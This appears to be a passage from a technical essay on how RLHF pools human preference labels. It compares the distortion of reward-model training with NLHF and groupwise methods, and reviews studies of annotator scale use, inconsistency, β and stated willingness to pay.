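Let β = 5, and suppose there are 1,000 possible responses. About 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from a and 0.01 from each of the others. The small group picks a over any other response 99.3% of the time, and the large group picks it 48.8% of the time. In the pooled labels, a wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also split evenly against each other, since everyone is indifferent between them.

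The labels would be identical if the small group's favourite were some other response. A developer can therefore only guess which response is the favourite, and with 1,000 responses the guess is almost always wrong. The average utility of a is 0.0247 and that of every other response is 0.00975, so a wrong guess loses a factor of 2.53.

If the number of responses grows and the large group's gain shrinks towards zero, the loss approaches

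(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Every method has a distortion of at least about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10.

The formula compares two slopes of the logistic curve. A tiny gain g raises someone's chance of choosing a response by about βg/4, which at β = 5 is 1.25 per unit of utility. A gain of 1 raises it by σ(5) − ½, or 0.49. The large group's tiny gains therefore count 2.53 times as much per unit of utility as the small group's large gains. If each person instead voted for a single option with a probability equal to their utility for it, the vote totals would estimate total utility correctly. Gölz and colleagues take that example from earlier work on voting.

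When people label several pairs each, the developer gets more information because they can compare one person's answers with each other. Even then, the bound applies to any method that rarely chooses a response that would lose a majority vote against every other response. Most voting rules that theorists consider reasonable have this property.

### Nash learning from human feedback

If nothing limits how far training can move the model, the standard method produces a model that always gives the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues compare it with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which doesn't score responses. NLHF looks for a mix of responses, meaning a probability of giving each one, that no other mix beats more than half the time. Game theory shows that such a mix always exists. If one response beats each of the others by a majority, NLHF always gives it.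 If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time, NLHF gives each of them a third of the time.

NLHF corrects some of the standard method's mistakes. In the earlier example, a reward model ranked B first although A had the highest average utility. NLHF would choose A, because A beat each rival 60% of the time. But it would still leave out the Pell Grant. With only two responses, both methods follow the majority.

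The proof of NLHF's guarantee is short. If a person has utility u for one response and v for another, the shape of the logistic curve implies

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

The right-hand side is linear in the two utilities, so the inequality also holds for averages over people and responses. Let u come from NLHF's mix and v from the mix with the highest average utility. That second mix can't beat NLHF's more than half the time, so the left-hand side averages at least zero. It follows that

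best average utility ≤ (1/(4ℓ)) × NLHF's average utility,

and 1/(4ℓ) is the same expression as in the lower bound. With one label per person, no method can guarantee more.

For the standard method, Gölz and colleagues have to use the inequality twice, which squares the factor. They don't know whether its distortion is really that high, but they construct cases that put it above NLHF's for every β. Their formulas give these values:

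| β | Chance of choosing the better response when the gain is 1 | NLHF's distortion | The standard method's distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

When choices are very noisy, the two methods have almost the same guarantee, and neither can lose much. The guarantees differ more as people choose more consistently. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. That implies a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for NLHF, a distortion they consider reasonable for a worst case.

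### When training has to stay near the starting model

Developers usually penalise the trained model for moving away from the model it started as. Gölz and colleagues represent this as a limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. They compare each method with the best model within that limit.

NLHF keeps the same guarantee whatever the limit, the starting model or the choice of pairs. The proof needs only one change, which is that the two mixes must both lie inside the limit. The standard method can do far worse than before, as an example with three responses shows:

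| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minority, 10/(10 + e^β) of the population | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 1/β | 0 | 1 |

Response c is the best, but the starting model almost never gives it, and the limit stops training from making it common. The starting model gives a and b equally often, and training can move the model freely between them. Response a is much better than b. At β = 10, the minority is only 0.045% of the population, so the average utility is 0.1 for a and 0.00045 for b.

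But nearly all the labels on a and b come from comparisons with c. Both lose badly. Response b wins about 5 comparisons in 10,000, mostly thanks to the minority, and a wins about 3.5. The reward model therefore scores b above a, even though a would beat b 73% of the time if annotators compared them directly. Training then moves the model to b and loses a factor of

e^β/(10β),

which is about 220 at β = 10. At β = 5 it is only about 3.

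The example requires an unusual dataset. For b to score higher at β = 10, c must appear in the comparisons over 3,000 times as often as a or b, but almost never among the starting model's responses. This couldn't happen if the developer drew the labelled responses from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly the standard method can do in that case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) report a partial answer from a follow-up by Oko and colleagues in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the starting model and caps extreme rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for NLHF, though perhaps with a larger constant.

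Gölz and colleagues prove that the standard method's distortion has no upper limit, whatever β is, if the developer's choice of one response in a pair can depend on the other. They therefore worry about Chatbot Arena, whose leaderboard comes from the same kind of fit and which deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Knowing which labels come from the same person

The lower bound depends on each person giving one anonymous label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* examines what a developer could gain from knowing more. It sorts people into types, each with its own reward function, and uses the average reward across types as the goal. These rewards have no separate noise parameter, so the average is in noise units.

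The smallest addition is to know that the same person gave two labels. The paper approximates the pooled win rate as

σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where m is the average gain, V is the variance of gains between people and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. Direct preference optimization keeps only the first term. Linked labels make it possible to estimate V, because they show how far the same people keep taking the same side.

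In the population from the previous section, 60% of people prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 1. At β = 1, A wins 42.3% of comparisons, while the first term alone gives 41.6% and the corrected formula gives 42.2%. At β = 5, A wins 37.6%, but the first term gives 15% and the corrected formula gives 48%. The correction is accurate when gains are small compared with noise, which is also when ordinary pooling does least harm.

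A developer could instead collect a label from every type on every pair, then keep only the pairs on which all types agree. This sounds as if it would throw away the disagreement that matters, but it gives the right answer. Suppose Ana gains 2 from a, Joel gains 0.5 from b, and both have β = 1. They both pick a 33.3% of the time and both pick b 7.4% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is

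e^2 × e^(−0.5) = e^1.5,

so the log odds among unanimous labels are 1.5, the sum of their gains from choosing a over b. Dividing by the number of types gives the average gain, 0.75.

Using only the labels on which all types agree wastes data. Ana and Joel disagree on 59% of their labels, and unanimity gets rarer with more types. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, with more than three types, a loss function that trains the language model directly can reliably find the best policy only if it ignores every case of disagreement. The paper suggests training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores, which uses all the labels but takes more computation.

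The paper tested the unanimous labels by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on real prompts and responses labeled by three types of simulated annotators, who preferred long, medium and short text respectively. A reward model trained on ordinary pooled labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For direct preference optimization, unanimous labels raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get these labels, the researchers drew fresh simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed. A developer with real annotators would have to pay for the discarded choices too.

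### Asking the same person again

Asking the same user a question repeatedly gives a different kind of information. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study a leaderboard that should rank language models by average utility. Each user compares the same two models on the same task d times. They ask how large d must be to get the ranking right, given as many users as necessary, when the smallest difference in average utility between any two models is Δ.

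The obvious method estimates each user's gain from their d answers, caps each estimate at 1 because no gain can exceed 1, and averages the estimates. A user whose true gain is 1 then sometimes gets an estimate that is too low but never one that is too high. Adding users doesn't remove this error, which shrinks only as 1/√d, so d must grow as 1/Δ².

Aiyer and Shao find better methods that need only about log(1/Δ) repeats, up to a constant that depends on β. They start from the identity

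gain = (1/β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …],

where p is the user's chance of choosing the first model and q = 1 − p. Here p³ is the chance that the first model wins three times in a row, so a user who answers three times provides an unbiased estimate of the first three terms. More generally, d answers cover d terms, and the remaining terms shrink exponentially with d. One of the methods estimates the gain of a user who chose the first model W times as

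(1/β)(H(W) − H(d − W)), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

With d = 1, this estimate only counts wins, as pooling does. In the population with a 60–40 split, pooling at β = 20 ranked A first, although B was better by 0.34 on average. Averaging the new estimate over many people still ranks A first if each person answers seven times, but it ranks B first once each person answers eight times.

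No method can improve on log(1/Δ) by more than a constant factor. The probability of any series of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Two populations in which p has the same first d moments therefore produce data with the same distribution, even if their average gains have opposite signs.

The constant can be large. With β = 5, Aiyer and Shao's bound on the error from the missing terms falls below 0.01 only after about 400 repeats. They also give a method that picks a random number of repeats for each user and weights later answers more heavily to make up for users who stopped early. In one synthetic experiment, this method needed between 1 and 2.24 repeats per user on average as Δ fell from 0.06 to 0.002.

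All of these methods assume that the developer knows β, that β is the same for everybody, and that people answer afresh each time. Even a few repeats would be a big change for Chatbot Arena, whose January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### Different responses for different groups

The methods so far produce one model for everybody, and a small group can do very badly under a guarantee about the whole population's average. Brodkey and colleagues point out that chatbots with user accounts have some information about their users and can respond to them differently. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and one label from each person.

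Each group's benchmark is the best single mix of responses for that group. As labels accumulate, the distortion bound for every group approaches (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), the same value that NLHF achieves for the whole population. The number of labels required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, though small groups need more people. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite response, and the limit on training allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst case does not improve.

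### Whether the worst cases are rare

A natural objection to all these bounds is that they rely on contrived populations. Nobody has found 2.5% of users who care intensely about one response while everyone else is almost indifferent. Distortion measures a method's loss on the worst-case population, and the typical loss may be much smaller.

Brodkey and colleagues provide some measurements. They took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one label per person. They then used held-out ratings to calculate the distortion in each of six groups, defined by things like age and coffee expertise. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen different personas. The average distortion of the worst-off group was:

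| | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In these runs, the simulated people always chose the option they rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β. The theoretical bound is also infinite in that case, so the losses were far below it. With β = 4, the bound is 2.07, and GLHF's worst group had a distortion of 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the answers.

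The coffee study supports the objection less than it first appears to. When coffees were served at random, the worst-off group fell only about 11% short of its benchmark, so there wasn't much to lose. The methods and the benchmark also had to stay fairly close to random serving. Still, NLHF did worse for at least one group than random serving did, despite having the best possible guarantee for the population. The second study has no human ratings, and neither study tested standard reward-model training.

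*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* estimated the rewards of different political groups from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, about 20%, changing how often each answer appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change which answer came first. In half of the 306, moving 23% of the probability between answers was enough to change the ranking. On a question about how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, the Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, while average reward ranked the last one, "not at all likely", highest. These rewards depend on an assumed choice model, and the paper doesn't report how much utility would be lost from the changes in ranking.

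The measurements suggest that losses are modest when nobody has much at stake, as with coffee. They are weak evidence about prompts where a few people have a lot at stake, such as questions about financial aid or medicine. Ordinary preference labels can't show how common such cases are, because the labels can split evenly even when a few people gain a lot from one response.

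## Evidence from labels that identify the annotator

Some datasets record who gave each label or rating, so researchers can check whether annotators differ in how they use a rating scale and in how consistently they choose. They have found both kinds of difference, but it is much harder to work out what those differences imply about gains in utility.

### Baselines and stretch

PRISM is a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the responses from 0 to 100. Each participant has a permanent ID. Raj used the dataset to test whether a reward model predicts ratings better when it accounts for how each person uses the scale.

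Raj first trained an ordinary pooled reward model on 26,876 preference pairs from PRISM. Write r for the score it gives a response. Raj then assumed that person j's ratings follow

rating = kⱼr + mⱼ + error.

Here mⱼ is the person's baseline, the rating they give a response that scores zero. The multiplier kⱼ is their stretch, the amount their rating rises when the score rises by one.

The 1,394 people in the analysis each gave between 6 and 144 ratings, and six ratings don't determine a line very well. Raj therefore pulled each person's estimates towards the average for everybody. The weight on the person's own estimate was

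(variance between people) ÷ (variance between people + sampling variance of this person's estimate),

so people with many ratings mostly kept their own line.

When Raj fitted one line for everyone, its predictions of ratings he had held back had a root-mean-square error of 25.5 points. Fitting separate lines reduced the error to 23.7 points, and pulling those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3, an improvement of 8.58% over the single line. The improvement was 7.55% when he predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.88% when he predicted ratings in conversations that the fit had not used. These gains seem real but modest, as most of the error remains after the correction.

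Nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting the baselines. Correcting only the baselines reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the stretch reduced it by 0.74%. The baseline correction helps even if the reward model's scores are shuffled to carry no information, because some people give higher ratings than others.

Annotators' baselines don't affect who gains more. If Ana rates everything 10 points higher than Joel does, the extra 10 points don't change the gap between her ratings of two responses. Like the constant in a utility scale, a baseline would matter only to a method that compares levels.

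Stretch could reflect how much a person gains from better responses. Suppose Ana's rating rises by 10 points for each unit of the score r and Joel's rises by 5. Ana might gain twice as much as Joel, or she might gain the same amount and use more of the scale. Joel might also have unusual tastes. Because r comes from pooled preferences, it predicts his ratings badly if he likes different things from most people, and this makes his line flatter. If Joel's utilities had a correlation of only 0.5 with r, his stretch would be half that of an otherwise similar person whose utilities correlated perfectly with r.

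Choices can't settle whether labels from different annotators reflect equal utility because, as Raj proves, multiplying a person's scores by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which of two responses scores higher. The corrected and uncorrected models therefore both predicted 68.34% of choices correctly. Raj reports that the correction did improve the predicted probabilities, reducing the average log-likelihood loss by 5.7%. He attributes this improvement to a minority of people with unusual baselines, which is puzzling because a baseline should cancel when one person compares two responses.

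The method reduced the error by only 0.47% on MultiPref, a dataset in which people compare responses on a five-point scale. Raj's formula had predicted an 18% reduction. Raj attributes the shortfall to the shape of the data, which doesn't fit the bell curves that the method assumes. Comparisons also leave little for a baseline correction to remove, which may have contributed.

A developer couldn't replace individual corrections with corrections for demographic groups. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. The only reliable relationship was between gender and baseline, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

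### Ratings and comparisons from the same experts

Asking for comparisons instead of ratings might avoid differences in how people use a rating scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected both from the same people. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The paintings were divided into three categories of 50, each judged by five of the specialists.

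The experts first studied reference paintings that illustrated the levels of a 1-to-5 scale, which they could look at again at any time. They then scored every painting on that scale. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings from their category, choosing one or declaring a tie.

The experts still used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this may reflect the paintings, since each category had its own experts. But Zhao and colleagues chose good, medium and poor paintings in every category, so the paintings seem unlikely to explain a range as wide as 10% to 81%.

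The experts' comparisons varied less than their ratings. The share of comparisons won by the painting labelled A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across experts, and the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Experts also agreed with each other more when making comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the paintings identically and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on only 28.7% when Zhao and colleagues turned their ratings into comparisons, counting equal scores as ties.

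This is good evidence that comparisons are better for finding out how experts rank paintings, but not that the experts gain equally from the better ones. Suppose Ana rates three paintings 1, 3 and 5, and Joel rates them 2, 3 and 4. If their choices match their ratings, they prefer the same painting in every pair. Ana may use more of the scale even though they appreciate the paintings equally. Or the best painting may delight her and the worst appal her, while Joel finds them all fairly pleasant. Because a comparison ignores the size of the gap between two paintings, it hides differences in gains as well as differences in scale use.

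The share of wins for painting A is even less informative, because it depends largely on which painting the software labels A, and two experts could have the same share while disagreeing about most pairs.

Zhao and colleagues note that comparisons alone produce a ranking in "arbitrary units". To place the ranking on a scale from 1 to 5, they used as anchors a few paintings that the experts had rated similarly. Two ways of fitting the comparisons gave scores that differed by only 0.16 points on average.

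The anchors put the paintings on a common scale, but not the experts' enjoyment of them. If Ana and Joel both give a painting a 4, they agree about where it belongs in the scoring guide, but one may enjoy it more than the other. This difference doesn't matter for training a model to score paintings.

### Inconsistent annotators and harm judgements

A person's ratings might also fail to reflect any stable view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person rated nearly identical items very differently. They used two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

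A pair of ratings counted as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms participant gave the highest possible harm rating to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and the lowest possible rating to another such request.

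Some of these pairs may not show inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 in PRISM involved identical prompts and responses, and people can reasonably rate different responses differently. The two reactor requests also had different wording. Their average ratings across all participants were 80 and 65, so participants as a group saw some difference between them, but far less than 100 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure to study what inconsistency does to harm judgements. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

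(variance of the person's ratings within the theme) ÷ (average variance of equally large random sets of the person's ratings).

The ratio is 1 for someone whose ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Dividing by each person's own variance removes most of the differences in how widely people spread their ratings. Most people had ratios below 1.

People with lower ratios judged the prompts to be more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues split the participants at the median, and the more consistent half's ratings averaged 13.2 points higher. This figure is the gap between the two halves, although their abstract describes it as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent annotators. If the halves are equal in size and everyone rates the same prompts, removing the less consistent half raises the overall mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

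They also report that filtering reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This comes from a simulation in which they repeatedly drew five participants and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 of 150, or 18.7%.

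Even 11% is a lot if the people removed were answering carelessly, but a high ratio may reflect careful judgement. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so someone who rates a question about avoiding theft as 5 and a request for a burglary plan as 95 has a high variance within the theme. Someone who rates everything about theft as 90 has a low variance, which could explain part of the link between low ratios and high harm ratings. Some prompts must also be so close to the threshold that removing any half of the participants would change the result, and the simulation has no comparison with removing people at random.

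If the link is real, a pooled reward model would lean towards the stricter group's views, because consistent annotators have more influence on it. Removing the other group would push the model further in that direction. Neither pooling nor removal has a clear connection to how much the people in each group stand to gain. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. As with Raj's corrections, demographic information did little to predict who was inconsistent.

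### A separate β for each annotator

A developer can estimate how reliable each annotator is instead of removing the unreliable ones. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, give each annotator a separate β but assume that everyone has the same utilities, as Shejole and colleagues did to detect spammers. The fitting procedure alternates between improving the estimates of the shared utilities and those of each β.

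Choices reveal only the product of an annotator's β and gain, so annotators' βs are comparable only if their utilities are shared. *Relatively Rational* (2024) applies the same idea to people training an AI agent and states this condition explicitly. Its method can find the ratio of two trainers' reliability "given shared utilities".

Xie and colleagues prove that when the assumption holds, reliability varies, and there is enough data, allowing for different βs gives more precise estimates of the shared utilities than treating everyone as equally reliable. One of their examples is couriers judging which delivery routes are harder. A wearable device could in principle measure the effort a route takes, and experienced couriers are presumably better at estimating it, so disagreement between couriers is mostly error.

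The assumption is much less plausible for questions of taste. Suppose nine annotators prefer formal responses and Joel prefers casual ones, and all ten always choose what they like. The model assigns every annotator the same utilities, so it fits Joel's choices by setting his β close to zero, as if he were guessing. The method, which is meant to discount careless annotators, therefore discounts Joel's labels because his taste is in the minority.

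Asking Joel the same questions again would reveal the mistake, because he would give the same answers. Zhao and colleagues included 30 repeated pairs for each of their experts, who gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard to judge and nobody declared a tie, the least consistent expert chose their preferred painting about 88% of the time and the most consistent about 97%. The product of β and gain would then be about 1.7 times as large for the most consistent expert as for the least consistent. With only 30 repeats per expert, chance could account for a good part of this difference, and even a precise estimate of the product would not separate β from the gain.

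### Taste and noise in other choice data

Economists met the same problem when they compared the tastes of different groups of consumers. Suppose they ask commuters in two cities to choose between bus routes, and fit a logistic model to the answers from each city:

| | Effect of 10 extra minutes | Effect of $1 extra fare |
|---|---|---|
| City 1 | −2 | −1 |
| City 2 | −1 | −0.5 |

The model estimates each effect multiplied by β. People in the second city may therefore care half as much about both time and money, but the table would look the same if they had the same utilities as people in the first city and chose less consistently, which could happen if the questionnaire was confusing.

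Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, warned that researchers could mistake differences in noise for differences in taste. They proposed a two-step test for comparing two groups. The researcher first fits one set of tastes to both groups, letting a single multiplier scale those tastes for one group, and checks whether this fits about as well as giving each group its own tastes. If it does, the researcher checks whether the multiplier differs from 1.

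The cities in the table pass the first step, because halving every number for the first city gives the numbers for the second. In both cities, people would pay $2 to save 10 minutes. If the numbers for the second city were −1 and −1, people there would pay only $1, and no change in noise could explain the difference.

A developer could use the same test on annotators, with features such as accuracy and length in place of time and fare. It would show whether people make different trade-offs, which pooled labels hide. But when only the multiplier differs, attributing the difference to noise is an interpretation. The results would be the same if people in the first city were just as noisy as people in the second and cared twice as much about both time and money. Anyone adding up gains across the two cities has to consider this possibility, but economists who only want to know how people trade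 time against money can ignore it, because the multiplier cancels out of the trade-off.

### How personalised reward models set the scale

A personalised reward model scores responses differently for different users. A developer who only wants to serve each user separately doesn't have to compare one user's gains with another's. That comparison becomes necessary when the developer averages the users' scores or decides whose request matters more.

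Most of these models learn from choices through the same logistic formula as a pooled model, with no separate β, so each user's scores are measured relative to the noise in that user's own choices. If two users have the same utilities but one chooses with half the noise, that user's score gaps will be twice as large. Giving each user their own utilities therefore removes the assumption of shared tastes but not the assumption of a shared scale.

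The amount of data can affect the scale too. If someone always picks a over b, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two scores grows, so the fit never settles on a finite value. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty on extreme scores. Suppose the penalty is half the square of the gap, and that Ana has labelled the pair 5 times and Joel 50 times, each always picking a. The best-fitting gap g maximises

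n log σ(g) − g²/2,

where n is the number of labels. It is about 1.2 for Ana and 2.8 for Joel. Averaging their scores would count Joel's preference more than twice as heavily as Ana's because he did more work.

Ratings offer a different unit. Raj's method keeps the pooled reward model unchanged and converts its scores into points on each person's own 0–100 scale. P-GenRM, a personalised reward model that Raj uses for comparison, sorts users into types and fits a line for each type. It reduced the error in predicting ratings in unseen conversations by 8.13%, against 5.88% for Raj's method. Adding up either method's predictions would treat a rating point as worth the same to everyone, so people who use the extremes of the scale would count for more in the total.

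A developer who thinks this unfair could work backwards and replace each rating by

(rating − mⱼ)/kⱼ.

This correction removes differences in stretch, so a one-unit difference in the reward model's score counts equally for everybody. It's right if stretch is only a habit of using the scale. If some people have a larger stretch because they gain more, it removes what the developer wanted to measure. Predicting ratings more accurately doesn't help the developer decide whether to apply the correction, because the fitted lines are the same in both cases.

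Pulling estimates towards the average also affects some people more than others. Raj's method improved predictions for 71.9% of people and made them worse for the rest. It moves the lines of people with few ratings most of the way to the average, so Raj recommends checking the effect on minorities when unusual raters matter to a decision.

### One set of records, several explanations

Suppose a developer has both ratings and repeated choices from two identified annotators. Ana rates a 40 points above b and picks it 88% of the time. Joel rates a 20 points above b and picks it 73% of the time. On both measures Ana appears to have the stronger preference. All of these explanations fit the records exactly:

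| | Ana's gain | Ana's β | Ana's rating points per unit of gain | Joel's gain | Joel's β | Joel's rating points per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gains more | 2 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| They gain equally | 1 | 2 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Joel gains more | 1 | 2 | 40 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |

In every row, gain times β is 2 for Ana and 1 for Joel, which gives choice rates of 88% and 73%. Gain times points per unit is 40 for Ana and 20 for Joel. More labels of either kind would measure these products more precisely but would not rule out any row. Other evidence, such as a payment or a response time, adds another column to the table unless somebody already knows how it relates to each person's gains.

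Identified labels are more useful for comparisons within one person. Suppose Ana rates the better response 40 points higher when she asks about medicine and 5 points higher when she asks for a poem. If she uses the scale the same way for both, she gains eight times as much from the better response in the first case. A developer could use this to give more weight to prompts where Ana has more at stake. The developer would need to know who gave each rating, because otherwise a large gap might come from someone who always gives extreme ratings.

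The first row of the table has the advantage of explaining both records with a single difference between Ana and Joel. The second row needs two, because Ana happens to be both more consistent and more emphatic. If the people with the most stretched ratings were usually also the most consistent in their choices, differences in gains would be a natural explanation. Zhao and colleagues collected the right kinds of data to check this, but fifteen experts are too few to settle it. A larger study would also have to account for personality, since a decisive person might give extreme ratings and stick to their choices without gaining more than anyone else.

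## Experiments that measure how strongly annotators prefer

Researchers have several ways to find out how much a choice matters to the person making it. They can ask annotators to say how much better the winning response is, to rate both responses, to name a price for getting the better one, or to answer the same question again. They can also time the choice. For one person doing one kind of task, each of these readings should change steadily as the gain grows. Treating the same reading from two people as the same gain takes a further assumption, which depends on the method:

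| Measure | What two people must share for equal readings to mean equal gains |
|---|---|
| Graded label, such as "much better" | How large a gain has to be before they use the phrase |
| Rating | How many points they add per unit of gain |
| Payment | How much a dollar matters to them |
| Response time | Reading speed, caution, and how quickly they notice a given gain |
| Repeated choices | The noise parameter β |

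Most experiments test whether such readings improve a reward model or a language model. An improvement requires only that the readings contain some information about each person's own preferences, so it is not evidence for the assumptions in the table.

### Graded labels and repeated choices

Graded labels cost little to collect, but each annotator decides where "slightly better" ends and "much better" begins. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites sixty years of behavioural research showing that people interpret the same question differently.

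Researchers can at least check whether a person's choice is more stable when they call an answer "much better". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model wrote one answer with access to personal information about the participant and the other without it. Participants picked the answer they would rather receive, so their labels reflect their own benefit, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had to guess what someone else wanted.

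Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) they had first marked "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had marked "slightly better".

If we ignore ties and assume that all pairs with the same label are alike, people chose their preferred answer about 85% of the time in the first group and 71% in the second. The log odds are 1.7 and 0.9, so a "much better" preference is about twice as strong as a "slightly better" one, relative to the person's own noise. But with so few pairs, the gap between 73.9% and 58.6% is only about 1.4 standard errors, and chance could explain it.

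A larger study could estimate the log odds separately for each participant, but a difference between two participants could still come from either their gains or their noise.

### Asking what a better response is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that ordinary preference labels don't record how much better one response is than another, even when all the labels come from one person. Correcting a dangerous medical error and correcting a spelling mistake each count as one win. This matters because training often has to trade one prompt off against another. In a direct preference optimization run they tracked, the loss ended higher than it started for 27% of prompts, even though the total loss fell.

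They prove that no algorithm can always make these trades correctly from error-free choices alone. For example, two language models may differ on two prompts, with the first model better on the first prompt and the second model better on the second. Someone who cares more about the first prompt and someone who cares more about the second would give identical labels but want different models. An algorithm given only the labels must pick the same model for both people.

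How often annotators choose one response over another does not reliably show how strongly they prefer it. They would pick a response without a spelling mistake nearly every time, just as they would pick one without a medical error. The Bradley–Terry model infers large gains from consistent choices, so it would infer a large gain in both cases, even if annotators cared much more about the medical error.

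Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference by willingness to pay. They hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of labelling language-model output, and showed them pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. For each pair, a labeler ranked the responses and stated the most they would be willing to pay to get the better one. The payments were hypothetical, which Whitfill and Slocum justify by citing research in which real and hypothetical payments were not very different.

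Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments this way. Labelers reported that naming a price made each judgment take roughly 6–10% longer. For some of the judgments, Whitfill and Slocum replaced dollars with a reference improvement worth 1 and asked labelers to value other improvements relative to it. The published dataset combines both kinds of judgment.

The values look sensible in the two printed examples. A labeler gave 6.34 to a pair in which one response explained common data structures and the other was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Another pair, in which both responses adequately explained the phrase "nuclear family", got 0.13.

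### How the payments compared with Bradley–Terry

Whitfill and Slocum report that the stated values clustered more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would and had thinner tails, which they present as two signs that the Bradley–Terry model misjudges strength of preference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model requires a logistic shape only for the random error in a choice, and the gains on different prompts can have any distribution.

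The other sign is that a model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than that of a model trained on choices. Some of this advantage came from the training objectives, since Whitfill and Slocum trained the first model to minimise squared error on payments and the second to predict choices. Still, a reduction of that size suggests that a model can learn something from the payments.

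### What training on payments changed

To train on payments, Whitfill and Slocum replace the logistic loss with

(r(w) − r(l) − payment)²,

where w is the preferred response and l is the other one. A response worth $5 more than its rival should then score five times as far ahead as one worth $1 more. Their experiments use a version of direct preference optimization with the same squared error.

Their most informative experiment used two language models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers gave both a choice and a payment for the responses to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, training on the payments favoured the labeler's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on the choices.

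The two methods favoured different models in 48 trials. In 12 of these, the labeler was indifferent, so either answer counted as correct. In the other 36, payments led to the correct answer 32 times and choices 4 times. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the published one after seeing promising results, so the true advantage of payments may be somewhat smaller. But this is good evidence that stated payments reveal how a person weighs one prompt against another.

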